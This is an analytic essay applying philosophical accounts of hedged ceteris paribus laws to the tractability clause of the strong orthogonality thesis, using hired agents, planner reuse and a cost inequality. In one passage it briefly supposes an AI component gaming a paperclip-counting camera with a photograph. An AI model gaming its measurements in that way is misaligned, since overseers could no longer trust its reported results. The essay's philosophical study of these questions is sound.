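In *Ceteris paribus laws*, Gerhard Schurz (2002) argues that "ceteris paribus" has several meanings, only one of which risks making a law empty. He first distinguishes exclusive hedges from comparative ones.

An exclusive hedge requires disturbing factors to be absent. It is definite if someone can specify the factors. For example, planets move in ellipses if no significant force acts on them except gravity between each planet and the sun. An exclusive hedge is indefinite if it rules out all disturbing factors, whatever they are, as in "Birds can fly, unless something prevents them." Penguins can't fly, nor can birds with broken wings or oil on their feathers, and any finite list will leave out some exceptions.

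A comparative hedge requires only that other factors be the same in the two cases compared. For example, other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in their blood is more likely to have an accident. The roads can be icy, as long as they are equally icy for the drunk driver and the sober one. The law of demand has both kinds of hedge, since it compares two situations with the same supply and also excludes price controls.

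Schurz concludes that all these kinds of law are testable except those with indefinite exclusive hedges, which he calls "almost vacuous". In a related distinction, *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (Schurz, 2014) explains that a law that holds when all other factors are equal is a claim about every value those factors might have, whereas a law that holds when all other factors are "right" is only a claim that some values of those factors would make it hold. If the second kind of law fails under one set of conditions, it may still hold under another.

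### Testing a comparative law without a list

Randomized experiments let scientists test a comparative law without knowing all the factors that have to be equal. Suppose researchers want to know whether alcohol makes drivers crash. They recruit 200 volunteers and toss a coin for each one to decide whether they drink vodka or water before a session in a driving simulator. The two groups will probably be similar in age, eyesight, tiredness and experience, and also in factors the researchers have never thought of, because the coin toss doesn't depend on any of them. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, and larger groups make big differences less likely.

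If the vodka drinkers crash significantly more often, this confirms the law, at least for people like the volunteers. To confirm it more generally, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other populations. Finding no significant difference is strong evidence against the law, even as a claim about everyone. So researchers can get evidence against a comparative law without first listing everything that might interfere.

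Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment similar beforehand, but it doesn't prevent the treatment from having side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teaching experiment in which pupils may learn more from a new method only because its novelty makes their teachers more enthusiastic.

### Two readings of the tractability clause

Whether the strong thesis is nearly empty depends on what kind of hedge the tractability clause is. If "any tractable goal" means "any goal, unless it is too hard in some way or other", the clause is an indefinite exclusive hedge, and the thesis is nearly empty, like the claim that birds can fly unless something prevents them.

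Yudkowsky's comparison with a hired agent suggests that the hedge can also be read as comparative. On this reading, the thesis is that an agent that wants paperclips can do at least as well at making them as one that makes them for money, given the same resources and the same search problem. Paperclips may be easy or hard to make, as long as the difficulty is the same for both agents.

The comparative reading also needs no special exclusion for the hash goal. A hired agent would make no progress on that goal, so an agent that wanted it for its own sake could not do worse. Yudkowsky's wording of the comparison on Arbital, which begins "To whatever extent", fits this reading.

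A defender might still require the wrong factors to be equal. Schurz's definition of a comparative hedge requires equality only in factors that the factor under study does not influence. Alcohol slows people's reactions, for instance, so researchers studying its effect on crashes should not compare only drunk and sober drivers who react equally fast, because that would exclude one of the ways alcohol causes crashes.

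Suppose that wanting paperclips makes an agent worse at designing successors that share its goal. Because the agent's final goal causes this difficulty, a defender of the thesis cannot insist on comparing the agent with a hired one that has the same difficulty. The facts about wire and factories should be the same for both agents, since they don't depend on why anyone wants paperclips. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky's rule that only object-level search counts towards a goal's difficulty. Without the rule, defenders could hold constant the very difficulties that the thesis rules out.

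In principle, researchers could test the comparative reading with a randomized experiment. They could take a large batch of identical untrained agents, train a random half to want paperclips and the rest to want money, and then pay the second group for each paperclip. They would not need a list of everything that can go wrong with an agent, but they would have to check for side effects, since training agents to want paperclips might also damage their general abilities. Because the thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal, a difference between the groups would count most directly against the design the researchers used.

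### Final goals and computing power

Schurz calls a comparative law unrestricted if it holds for all values of the other factors. In classical physics, for example, pushing harder on a body in some direction increases its acceleration in that direction, whatever its mass and whatever other forces are acting on it.

According to the encyclopedia, Schurz proved that when several independent factors determine an outcome, an unrestricted comparative law connects one of them with the outcome if and only if the factors do not interact, in a technical sense he defines. Roughly, factors interact when the effect of one depends on the values of the others. For instance, fertilizer may help a crop in wet soil but damage it in dry soil.

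The physical example shows that a law about the direction of an effect requires less than one about its size. A harder push always produces more acceleration, but the increase is twice as large in a body with half the mass. The strong thesis requires more than agreement in direction, so it would not hold if extra computing power helped every agent at least a little but helped agents with some final goals much more than others.

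Let *P*(*g*, *r*) be the number of paperclips an agent makes with final goal *g*, *r* units of cognitive resources such as computing power, and the best design for that goal. According to the strong thesis, neither wanting paperclips nor wanting the money paid for them makes the search harder. So an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants the money should make equal numbers of paperclips with equal computing power, however much they have. The thesis therefore implies that final goals and cognitive resources do not interact in producing capability.

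The following invented numbers show what this would look like, in millions of paperclips a day.

| Final goal | 1 unit of computing power | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Paperclips | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 20 million paperclips, whichever goal the agent has. If the numbers were as follows instead, the two factors would interact:

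| Final goal | 1 unit of computing power | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Paperclips | 40 | 50 | 55 |

Here the first tenfold increase adds 20 million paperclips for the agent that wants money, but only 10 million for the agent that wants paperclips. The second adds 20 million and 5 million, respectively. The thesis would be false, because the agents have the same search problem but the one that wants paperclips gets less from the same resources. But researchers who tested only the smallest agents would not notice anything wrong.

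The strong thesis requires the gap between the agents to be zero as well as constant, so an absence of interaction is not enough to make it true. Suppose the agent that wants paperclips made 30, 50 and 70 million of them. Each increase in computing power would help both agents equally, but one would always be 10 million paperclips behind. With these numbers, an agent would fall behind by that much if it wasted about 68% of its computing power. The constant loss of resources in Christiano's suggestion about sensory inputs could have this effect.

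A constant gap also makes it harder to apply the looser versions of the thesis, on which an agent need only be, say, 95% as efficient as its rivals. If researchers compare paperclip output, the lagging agent is 75% as productive as its rival with 1 unit of computing power and 87.5% as productive with 100. If the pattern continued, it would reach 95% with a hundred million units. If they compare the computing power each agent needs for the same output, the lagging agent is only about 32% as efficient at every level. It would therefore eventually pass the 95% test if efficiency were measured by output, but never if it were measured by computing power. The strict thesis avoids this problem because a gap of zero in paperclips is also a gap of zero in computing power.

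According to the encyclopedia, causes usually interact in even moderately complex systems. This is some reason to expect interaction in an intelligent agent, which is certainly complex. However, defenders of the thesis need only one design for each goal in which the goal does not interact with the agent's resources, and engineers can look for such designs. How causes combine in crops or economies is therefore weak evidence about the best possible agents. Christiano's suggestion that even small components may have to reflect the whole agent's goal is more relevant, because it would limit how far any design could separate the goal from the resources.

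If the second table were right, a defender could still restrict the thesis to agents with no more than 1 unit of computing power. This would add a definite exclusive hedge to the comparison. The restricted thesis would be testable, and true of these two goals. But it would be of little use to Yudkowsky, whose thesis also covers agents far more capable than people.

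## When an exception may be excused

If the tractability clause only compares an agent with a hired one, failure at the hash goal needs no excuse, because the hired agent fails too. But a defender of the strong thesis may instead read the clause as "unless the goal is too hard", and must then decide which failures are due to the goal's difficulty. Defenders of hedged laws face the same problem when a bird can't fly or a price doesn't rise, and they have proposed several tests for telling a fair excuse from an evasion.

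### Excuses in running and chemistry

In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) imagines a man called Jones who says he can run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus. Jones tries and fails, then explains that he didn't mean on a muddy track, with a bad leg, or anything of that sort. He tries again in good health on a dry track and fails again. When he then blames the date, the third Sunday in March, his claim no longer has a definite meaning.

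Lange doesn't think the words "anything of that sort" are the problem, because Jones's listeners could have told him beforehand that a heavy cold is like a bad leg and that a date is not. Chemists rely on the same kind of understanding when they use the law of definite proportions, according to which a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random, so one ruby may contain five times as much chromium as another for the same amount of oxygen. Long-chain molecules are also exceptions, because they vary in length. A chemist who knows this can argue that the mineral olivine is like ruby, since iron and magnesium replace each other in it, and that nylon is like the other long-chain molecules.

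The chemist can make this argument without first checking whether a sample of olivine obeys the law. According to Lange, a hedge is meaningful only if people can justify calling something a disturbance without first finding out whether the law held, and Jones's hedge doesn't meet this condition.

Earman and Roberts worry that scientists could quietly change an unwritten understanding to fit new data. They compare this to astrologers who claim that, other things being equal, the time of your birth determines your personality, and add that only a qualified astrologer can tell when the rule applies. Lange replies that writing the exceptions down doesn't guarantee honesty either. If chemists had listed "polymers" as an exception and then come across DNA, which doesn't quite fit the definition, they could all have insisted that it did. In both cases, the protection is that somebody can give reasons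 against the decision.

The hash goal could serve as an example to compare new goals with, as ruby does for new cases in chemistry. A new goal would be like the hash goal if nobody, whatever their reason for pursuing it, had a better method than trial and error. But people who argue about AI have far fewer agreed examples than chemists, so they may sincerely disagree about whether a new goal is like the hash goal.

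### Completers

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to show that psychology can have laws even though people often break them. Thirsty people drink, for example, but not if they have no water or their throats are paralysed. Psychologists may be unable to list every such obstacle in psychological terms, but Fodor thought neurologists or physicists might be able to list the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his proposal. Thirst may be a different physical state in different brains. A "completer" for one of these states is a further condition that, together with the state, guarantees that the person drinks, although neither guarantees it alone. In the simplest version of the proposal, "ceteris paribus, thirsty people drink" is true if every physical state that amounts to thirst has a completer.

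Stephen Schiffer objected that some of these states probably have no completer. Fodor therefore agreed to excuse a state without a completer for this law, as long as it had completers for enough other laws about thirst. Mott (1992) replied with an absurd law: ceteris paribus, thirsty people eat salt. Probably no state of thirst has a completer for that law, but each has completers for many sound laws, such as that thirsty people look for water. Fodor's rule therefore excuses all the thirsty people who don't eat salt.

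As a repair, Silverberg proposed requiring that enough of the other states have completers for the very law in question. This rules out the salt example. But Earman and Roberts report that Silverberg was not satisfied with it, because "enough" is as vague as "ceteris paribus".

### Independent explanations

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) compared a hedged law to a cheque. Anyone who asserts the law promises to explain each exception by something independent of the law, and if they can't, the cheque was worthless. In Earman and Roberts's summary, "ceteris paribus, As are Bs" is true and has content if it meets three conditions:

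1. A and B are the kinds of property that can appear in laws. This rules out artificially constructed properties, and perhaps any that mention a particular place or object.
2. Whenever an A is not B, some separate fact explains why, and also explains something else. The something else must not follow logically from the failure or be an effect of it.
3. In at least one actual case, either the law explains why an A is B, or a separate fact of the kind just described explains why an A is not.

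The second condition rules out Jones's excuse that it was the third Sunday in March, because the date explains nothing except his own failure. Mud on the track would meet the condition, since it would also explain why the other runners were slow.

However, the conditions also admit laws that nobody believes. Earman and Roberts's example is "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its behavior when heated. Similar explanations exist for glass and wooden balls. Earman and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that white substances are safe to eat. Many are safe, and chemists can explain why each of the others is poisonous.

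The explanations are good, but being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey could add that A must be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts doubt that this would help, because they think we understand this kind of relevance only through the idea of a law, which is the idea that needed explaining.

Schurz proved in 2001 that the problem affects almost every pair of properties. Suppose that some As are Bs and some are not, and that whether something is B always has a deterministic cause that researchers could identify independently. Then any A that is not B has such a cause, so the second condition excuses it. There is at least one such exception, so the third condition also holds. "Ceteris paribus, As are Bs" is therefore true for any A and B fit to appear in laws. The same argument works with "not B" in place of "B", so "ceteris paribus, As are not Bs" is also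 true.

According to the encyclopedia, such a law means only that for each A, there is some independently identifiable condition C that it satisfies, such that one of these is true without exception:

- everything that is both A and C is B;
- everything that is both A and C is not B.

This is little more than the claim that being B or not B always has a deterministic cause. Schurz therefore called these laws almost vacuous, and one of his examples of a law that would pass the test is "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". The claim does have some content, because it would be false if chance played a part, as it does in radioactive decay. The test is therefore too strict as well as too lax, since a sensible hedged law about anything that involved real chance would fail it.

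Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives the example of the law that all human beings with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent. Growing up among people who speak that way is a completer for this law. It also explains other things about a person, so it meets Pietroski and Rey's independence requirement.

In a later paper, Woodward used an example from physics. An object of mass *m* and charge *q* accelerates at *n* metres per second squared in an electric field of strength *mn*/*q*, if no other force acts on it. The field wouldn't accelerate an uncharged object, so it counts as a completer. It follows that, ceteris paribus, all charged objects accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, and also at 20 or any other rate. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* describes this as an objection to the permissiveness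 of completers, which admit claims that are not even usually true.

### Changing one thing

Woodward instead asks what would happen if someone changed A and nothing else that matters to B. He calls such a change an intervention. For instance, a barometer usually falls before a storm. To find out whether its reading causes storms, you could let a random number generator choose readings and nail the needle in place at each one. Storms would occur or not as before, so the reading doesn't cause them.

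An intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it changes, not through side effects such as the extra enthusiasm of teachers trying a new method.

In Woodward's terms, a generalization is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions, even if it has exceptions elsewhere. Woodward discusses a study of New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972, in which a change from below-average to above-average coverage in the *Union Leader* was associated with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the newspaper's candidate. The coverage may have caused this increase even if a liberal Los Angeles newspaper could not have had the same effect on its conservative neighbours.

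The law about spheres fails this test. If you hammer a copper ball into a cube, it still conducts electricity, and if you mould a block of rubber into a ball, it still doesn't.

For the strong thesis, the intervention would be switching an agent's final goal between paperclips and money. Woodward is mainly interested in generalizations that relate a change in one thing to a change in another, whereas the thesis denies that any such relation need exist. But an intervention can also provide evidence that there is no relation, as it does with the barometer.

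### Mechanisms and lists

In *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, Strevens (2012) argues that scientists can use a hedge without fully knowing its content. On his account, "ceteris paribus, ravens are black" means that the natural mechanism that colours ravens makes them black when the conditions it requires hold, nothing interferes with it and nothing undoes its effects. A raven that someone has bleached is therefore irrelevant to whether the claim is true.

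Strevens imagines scientists who find grey ravens that seem otherwise normal and conclude that the law that ravens are black is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had stopped the birds' feathers from turning fully black. They would then say that the grey ravens had never been a counterexample, although nobody at the time could have said what excused them.

This doesn't excuse everything. If the natural mechanism had made ravens grey, the law would have been false. Strevens also discusses the economist A. W. Phillips's hypothesis that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Many economists believed it after the Second World War, but then inflation and unemployment rose together. One mechanism does work as the hypothesis says, but only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. Defenders can't save the hypothesis by saying it was always about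 this mechanism, because economists had meant it to describe the mechanisms actually at work in Western economies.

Strevens's account may leave scientists waiting decades to find out whether an excuse was good. *The epistemology of hedged laws* (Kowalenko, 2011) describes a way to give a hedge definite content at once. One study of diet found that, other things being equal, women who ate at least five ounces of nuts a week had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Kowalenko takes the "other things" to be the factors the researchers controlled for in their statistical model, such as age, smoking and high blood pressure. If they add another factor, they make a new claim with a different hedge. By this standard, Jones makes a new claim each time he adds an exception, and he needs another race to support it.

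Kowalenko's approach also bears on an argument by Earman and colleagues that nobody can test a hedged law. To get a prediction from one, researchers must assume that other things are equal. If they can check this assumption, they can write it into the law and drop the hedge. If they can't, the test depends on an assumption they can't check. A defender of the strong thesis can drop the hedge by replacing "tractable" with a condition people can check, such as "a hired agent could do it".

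### Four agents that fail

To apply these tests to the tractability clause, we need a claim with some exceptions, such as "other things being equal, a well-designed agent makes good progress towards its final goal". This claim is cruder than the strong thesis, which requires only one good design for each goal, but the same excuses are available for both.

Four hypothetical agents make no progress. The first wants the hash of the universe's quantum state to be 0. The second wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. The third wants as much phlogiston as possible. The fourth wants paperclips. Its builders used the same methods that had given them capable agents before, but it remains unintelligent and nobody knows why.

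The table shows whether each test excuses the failure.

| Test | Hash | Apples | Phlogiston | Dull paperclip-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange: could you justify the excuse without knowing the result? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fodor: are there enough completers? | Yes, under the revised rule | Yes, under the revised rule | Yes, under the revised rule | Probably |
| Pietroski and Rey: is there an independent explanation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an unknown one counts |
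| Woodward: would the agent fail even if it only wanted to be paid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the cause |
| Strevens: did the agent's planning lack something it needs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the cause |

The exception for the hash goal is the easiest to excuse, because it is hard to find an input with a chosen SHA-512 hash. The same difficulty lets a software company publish a file's hash and trust that nobody will pass off a different file as the original. If someone discovered a shortcut, this reason for the exception would no longer hold, but the agent would still have no way to record the quantum state of the universe.

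The goal about apples fits Pietroski and Rey's test a little awkwardly, because the test was meant for facts that interfere with a law, and nothing is interfering with this agent. But the fact that no number is both even and odd does explain other things, such as why two players never both win the same round of odds and evens.

Fodor's original rule would not excuse any of the first three agents, since no further condition could make them succeed. His revised rule would, because they obey other laws about agents with goals. For example, they gather information and try to get more computing power. The original rule probably does excuse the dull paperclip-seeker, because some repair would presumably make it capable.

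The phlogiston-seeker fails because there is no phlogiston. Chemists have good independent evidence for this, including that metals get heavier when they burn. The agent may still be intelligent. If it worked out for itself that phlogiston doesn't exist, it would be a good chemist, but it would still have nothing to collect. Strevens thinks that hypotheses about how phlogiston behaves are defective rather than false, because there is no mechanism for them to describe. Perhaps the goal is defective too, because its builders never properly specified what the agent should count. An agent hired to collect phlogiston would have the same trouble with its instructions.

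The dull paperclip-seeker is the hardest exception to excuse. A defender of the thesis might say that paperclips must be harder to make than anyone thought, but if the only evidence for this is the agent's failure, the excuse is no better than blaming the failure on the date.

Whether Pietroski and Rey's account excuses an exception depends on whether an explanation must be known or need only exist. If it need only exist, then in a deterministic world it almost certainly does, and the defender can excuse the agent without investigating, but if somebody has to produce it, the engineers must find out what went wrong. Woodward complains that Pietroski and Rey confuse whether a factor is independent with whether anyone can describe it without just saying that the law holds except when it doesn't.

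Suppose the engineers find a crack in a memory chip. They can see it under a microscope, and it also explains why the machine had trouble running other programs. The agent would have been just as dull if it had wanted money. Like a faulty power supply, the crack is a good excuse that has nothing to do with the tractability of the agent's goal. The engineers should replace the chip and try again.

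Suppose they find instead that wanting paperclips for their own sake gradually scrambles an agent's memory. The scrambling is a separate fact from the agent's wanting paperclips. It explains both why the agent makes so few paperclips and why it has become bad at chess, so it meets Pietroski and Rey's second condition as well as the crack does. But this is the kind of goal-specific difficulty that the strong thesis rules out. Pietroski and Rey's test would therefore let a defender excuse an exception to the thesis by citing evidence against it.

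Woodward's test distinguishes the two cases. The engineers can make the agent want money instead, and pay it for paperclips. It will stay dull if the chip is cracked, but not if the old goal was scrambling its memory. Strevens's test gives the same answer, because the crack is like the pollutant that affected the grey ravens, while the scrambling is like a natural mechanism that makes ravens grey. Until the engineers know the cause, they should treat the dull agent as some evidence against the thesis and be ready to change their minds.

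Even the scrambling would be direct evidence only against that design, since another design might avoid it. Phillips's defenders could not make a similar defense, because his hypothesis was about economies that already existed.

### A rival thesis

One rival claim is that, other things being equal, intelligence brings benevolence. Without the hedge, this claim would conflict with the strong thesis, because it would imply that a brilliant agent that cared only about paperclips could not exist.

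The rival thesis easily passes Pietroski and Rey's test. A brilliant accountant who cheats pensioners out of their savings might have grown up among swindlers, which would explain both his callousness and his talent for forging signatures. If a highly capable AI doesn't care about people, its training may explain both its indifference and its prose style. Intelligence and benevolence seem to be suitable terms for a law of psychology, and one exception explained in this way is enough to meet the third condition.

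The opposite claim, that intelligence brings cruelty, passes for the same reasons, since any kind genius may have had kind parents. So a thesis may have little content even if its defender can explain every exception independently. This applies to both claims about intelligence and to the strong orthogonality thesis.

Requiring a correlation as well would not help much. Suppose a survey found that cleverer people give more to charity, and psychologists could explain every clever miser. Earman and colleagues would accept the survey and the explanations, but ask what anyone adds by concluding that, ceteris paribus, intelligence brings benevolence. The conclusion implies no further predictions, even about the next group of people, let alone about machines. Earman and colleagues suggest that "ceteris paribus, smoking causes cancer" is useful mainly as shorthand for more precise findings, such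 as the rates of lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers.

Earman and Roberts take a stricter condition from Mott, that a hedged law is not true if scientists can systematically produce exceptions to it using the methods of their own science. Anyone can make as many rubber balls as they like, so the law about spheres fails. If engineers could reliably build agents that were both brilliant and cruel, the rival would fail too, unless its defenders added an explicit exception for such agents. People could also build any number of hash-seekers, but the strong thesis already has a clause that excludes them.

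Woodward's approach suggests a condition that applies more directly to both theses. A hedged claim should imply what would happen if someone changed the feature it is about and left everything else alone, and its defenders may not excuse an exception by citing an effect of that change. This limit on excuses extends the rule that a comparative hedge may not hold constant anything the factor under study influences.

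For the rival thesis, the feature is intelligence. If engineers make an agent much more intelligent without otherwise changing its training or circumstances, it should become more benevolent. If it doesn't, a defender could still blame bad training, but would have to specify in advance which kinds of training block the effect, and the claim would then apply only to agents without them. The defender can't excuse a case where the agent becomes less benevolent because it is now clever enough to see through its builders' moral arguments, since the extra intelligence caused the change.

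In the strong thesis, the relevant feature is whether an agent has a goal as its final goal or pursues it for pay. If having it as a final goal makes every design worse at achieving it, the thesis is false, even if the cause is scrambled memories.

This condition makes the two theses predict different things, though it doesn't show that either is true. Suppose engineers made paperclip maximizers more and more intelligent. If the strong thesis is true, at least one design could go on wanting only paperclips without falling behind agents with other goals. If the rival thesis is true, even that design should become kinder unless one of the named kinds of training prevents it. A weaker rival, that intelligence makes most agents kinder, is compatible with the strong thesis, because the strong thesis is not about most agents.

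The rival's defenders could choose a single excuse, as Yudkowsky did with tractability, and say, for example, that intelligence brings benevolence unless the agent is ignorant of some moral truth. But if the only sign of this ignorance is that the agent isn't benevolent, they are in the same position as Jones. A defender of the strong thesis is in that position too if they can only tell how hard a goal is by seeing how well the agents that want it perform.

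## Measuring tractability without looking at the agent

You can find out how hard a job is by paying someone who doesn't love doing it, without studying people who do. A removal firm's price for moving a piano depends on the piano and the stairs, not on whether anybody enjoys carrying pianos. Yudkowsky applies the same method to goals in his comparison with a hired agent.

### Paying for paperclips

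On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip, or even a galaxy's worth of resources. With pay this high, nobody can blame a poor result on lack of effort. The strong thesis is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do at least as well as anyone who makes them for the pay, even a superintelligent version of you.

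Bitcoin miners already pursue an easier version of the hash goal for money. They look for inputs whose hash, under a relative of SHA-512, begins with enough zeros. Nobody knows a much better method than trial and error, so each extra binary zero doubles the expected number of tries. Getting 20 zeros takes about a million tries on average, and 40 takes about a trillion. A miner who wanted these hashes for their beauty would need just as many.

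In this case, anyone can estimate the difficulty without watching an agent. That isn't possible for paperclips, but a hired agent's costs can serve as an estimate.

Yudkowsky's rule about object-level search limits what a defender of the thesis may add to this estimate. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips uses 130 hours of computing time to make a million of them. It spends 90 hours working out how to get wire and run factories, and 40 making sure that its next version will want paperclips too. A defender can't say that making a million paperclips simply takes 130 hours. If a hired agent can make them in 90, the other 40 hours count against the thesis.

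A hired agent may also need to look after itself, for example by backing up its memory. If both agents spend 10 hours on backups, the difference between their totals stays the same. Only special trouble that comes with some final goals and not others counts against the thesis. Yudkowsky's example is trouble that arises whenever the goal is anything other than being nice to all sapient life.

### The comparison as an inequality

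The letters *S* and *A* stood earlier for the difficulty of achieving a goal and the difficulty of all the thinking done by an agent that has it. The payment comparison makes them measurable. Choose a target score on the goal *U*, such as a million paperclips, and measure cost in hours of computing time. Then:

- *S*(*U*) is the least cost at which any hired agent reaches the target;
- *A*(*U*) is the least cost at which any agent with *U* as its final goal reaches it.

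The strong thesis, with some tolerance, is that for every tractable goal *U*,

*A*(*U*) ≤ (1 + *e*) · *S*(*U*) + *c*.

Here *e* allows for losses that grow with the size of the job, and *c* allows for a one-time loss. Taken literally, "no extra difficulty" would mean both are zero. A goal is tractable if *S*(*U*) is within some budget chosen beforehand.

Suppose that *e* is 0.05, *c* is 10 hours, and a hired agent can reach the target in 1,000 hours. The thesis then implies that some agent that wants paperclips can reach it in 1,060 hours. If the best possible agent that wants paperclips needs 1,200 hours, the thesis is false, because one such goal is enough to refute it.

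Half of this refutation is easy to establish, because an agent that does the job for pay in 1,000 hours proves that *S*(*U*) is at most 1,000. The other half is much harder, because a critic has to show that every agent that wants paperclips would need more than 1,060 hours, including agents nobody has thought of. A defender has the opposite problem. One good agent that wants paperclips proves that *A*(*U*) is low, but a hired agent that needs far fewer hours might still turn up.

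Both sides have to fix *e* before they see any results. Otherwise, a defender could set *e* to about 0.2 if the result was 1,200 hours, or to about 4 if it was 5,000. Both sides also have to use the same *e* for every goal. If each goal could have its own, the inequality would hold for any goal that some agent could pursue for its own sake with a finite number of hours, however large, and the strong thesis would reduce to the weak one.

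Researchers also need to fix the constant *c*, because with a *c* of a million hours, no small experiment could count against the thesis. Once *c* is fixed, they can make it matter less by choosing bigger jobs.

### Reusing the hired agent's planner

There is a simple argument that the inequality holds. Suppose that a hired agent is already good at making paperclips. Some part of it, the planner, works out which actions will produce the most paperclips, and the agent carries out the plan because it wants the money. An engineer could take the planner and connect it directly to the machinery that acts:

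1. Ask the planner what to do now in order to get the most paperclips.
2. Do it.
3. Give the planner the results and go back to step 1.

This machine makes paperclips because it chooses actions by how many paperclips it expects them to produce, not because it wants money. The loop is no more complicated for a hard goal than for an easy one. The machine's description of a paperclip also doesn't need to be longer than the hired agent's, since the hired agent had to know what the aliens would pay for. So *A*(*U*) exceeds *S*(*U*) by at most a constant.

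The argument depends on the planner working equally well no matter who asks. Yudkowsky defends something like this with David Hume's observation that statements about what is seem different in kind from statements about what ought to be. "How many paperclips would this factory make?" is purely a question of fact, so you can answer it without deciding whether paperclips are worth making. Yudkowsky suggests thinking of a paperclip maximizer as built entirely out of such questions.

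Arbital considers the objection that a similar argument would seem to show that a brilliant mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. An accountant paid to write "5" in the ledger would still use 4 to work out how much wire to order. A machine that really believed the answer was 5 would need the mistake in its planner, which would then order the wrong amount of wire. Changing the machine's goal from money to paperclips, by contrast, doesn't alter the planner's arithmetic.

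Another worry is that an agent that wants only paperclips would be too narrow to study anything else, such as electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a good planner will recommend it. Anyone who thinks the agent would neglect the subject and make fewer paperclips as a result is claiming to know a better plan than the planner's.

However, an agent can't investigate everything, and its goal affects which questions it spends time on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that what organisms learn depends on what they need. A planner trained on share prices might know little about wire. But this doesn't matter much if the hired agent already had a good reason to learn about wire because the aliens pay for paperclips.

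### Armstrong's versions

Armstrong had earlier used several similar constructions to argue that agents with almost any goal are possible. He starts by observing that some people would do almost anything with a gun to their head. The gun changes what they try to do, but not how clever they are. He then puts the gunman and the victim into the same AI. The gunman can be a simple program that checks whether the goal is being met and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if it isn't. In a milder version, a company pays an employee, and the money is a signal inside the AI.

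This machine may not have the company's goal as its final goal, because the employee inside it still wants the money. By Armstrong's informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The combined machine meets this definition only as long as the employee can't find an easier way to get paid. If a camera counts the paperclips, the employee might hold up a photograph of some. Connecting the planner directly to action avoids having an employee who wants something else.

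In another of Armstrong's constructions, a superintelligent "oracle" answers questions about what different actions would lead to. If you attached it to an AI of human ability with goal *G*, the AI could ask about its options and choose the one that would best achieve *G*. Armstrong concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is wrong, nobody can build an oracle.

This is a good argument for the weak thesis, but it doesn't limit how much computation planning takes. If a plan involves 30 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a billion possible plans, too many for the AI to sensibly ask about one at a time. The inequality requires the planner to answer both of Yudkowsky's questions, so it must be able to predict what a given plan would do and also search for a good one.

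### Agents with no separate planner

Many AI systems don't have a planner that an engineer could remove. *Orthogonality is expensive* gives the example of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns directly which actions tend to earn reward. Its knowledge of the world and its goal are mixed together, so it may do very badly if someone changes the reward. People build such systems anyway because they need much less computation than systems that plan every step from scratch. A system that keeps its knowledge and goal separate also has to learn facts that are useless for its present goal, in case they are useful for another one.

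A general planner that can serve any goal may need far more resources than a system specialized for one. But as a commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* points out, the usual thesis requires only that some AI be possible for each goal. The AI that pursues paperclips can therefore be an entirely different machine from the one that pursues stamps.

Specialization may even help the defender. If the cheapest hired agent has learned habits that are useful only for making paperclips, the engineer can keep all the habits and leave out the pay. But the resulting machine may not have a final goal. Suppose its habits work only in one factory, and it keeps making the bending motions after the wire runs out. By Armstrong's definition, it doesn't have paperclips as its goal, because it doesn't reach similar outcomes from different starting points. The engineer would need a design that is both cheap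 and flexible enough to meet that definition.

### What the argument leaves open

For a short job, the planner argument is close to a proof. If an engineer can separate a hired agent's planner from its desire for money, and the planner works equally well afterwards, then *A*(*U*) can exceed *S*(*U*) only by what the loop adds. The argument doesn't require knowing how hard the goal is or observing how any agent that wants it performs.

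An agent on a long job may need to change itself, and then its reasons for acting could matter. A paid agent that comes to think paperclips are pointless can carry on for the money, but the engineer's machine has no second reason. A comment on Arbital distinguishes the difficulty of accomplishing a goal from the difficulty of holding it. The planner argument shows only that the machine can accomplish as much as the hired agent while it still holds the goal. Theorems about reflective stability would have to settle whether it can keep the goal when it redesigns itself.

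Armstrong suggests a way to avoid this problem. A kind and moral AI might agree to pursue some goal *G* for a day in return for a sufficiently good reward afterwards. You could switch it off at the end of the day without giving it the reward, then start a fresh copy the next morning. No copy would run long enough to change its mind. Armstrong admits that whether tricks like this work depends on the details of the AI. If this one works, the arrangement as a whole pursues *G* indefinitely.

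If each copy spends one of its 24 hours of computing time reading the previous copy's notes, only 23 hours are left for useful work. This adds about 4% to the computing time needed for as long as the job lasts, so it belongs in *e*, not *c*.

The same distinction applies to self-improvement. If an agent has to check once that its new planner will still serve *U*, and this takes 10 hours, those hours count toward *c*. If it spends 5% of its computing time on such checks for as long as it exists, that 5% counts toward *e*. If the checks take up a growing share as it becomes more capable, no fixed *e* will be enough, and the thesis is false even though the agent did very well at first.

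Agents may also have trouble when their concepts change. Geraschenko asked on Arbital whether a paperclip maximizer might stretch its definition of a paperclip once it learns that static electricity can hold papers together. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask, whereas a hired agent could ask the aliens paying it whether they would pay for static electricity.

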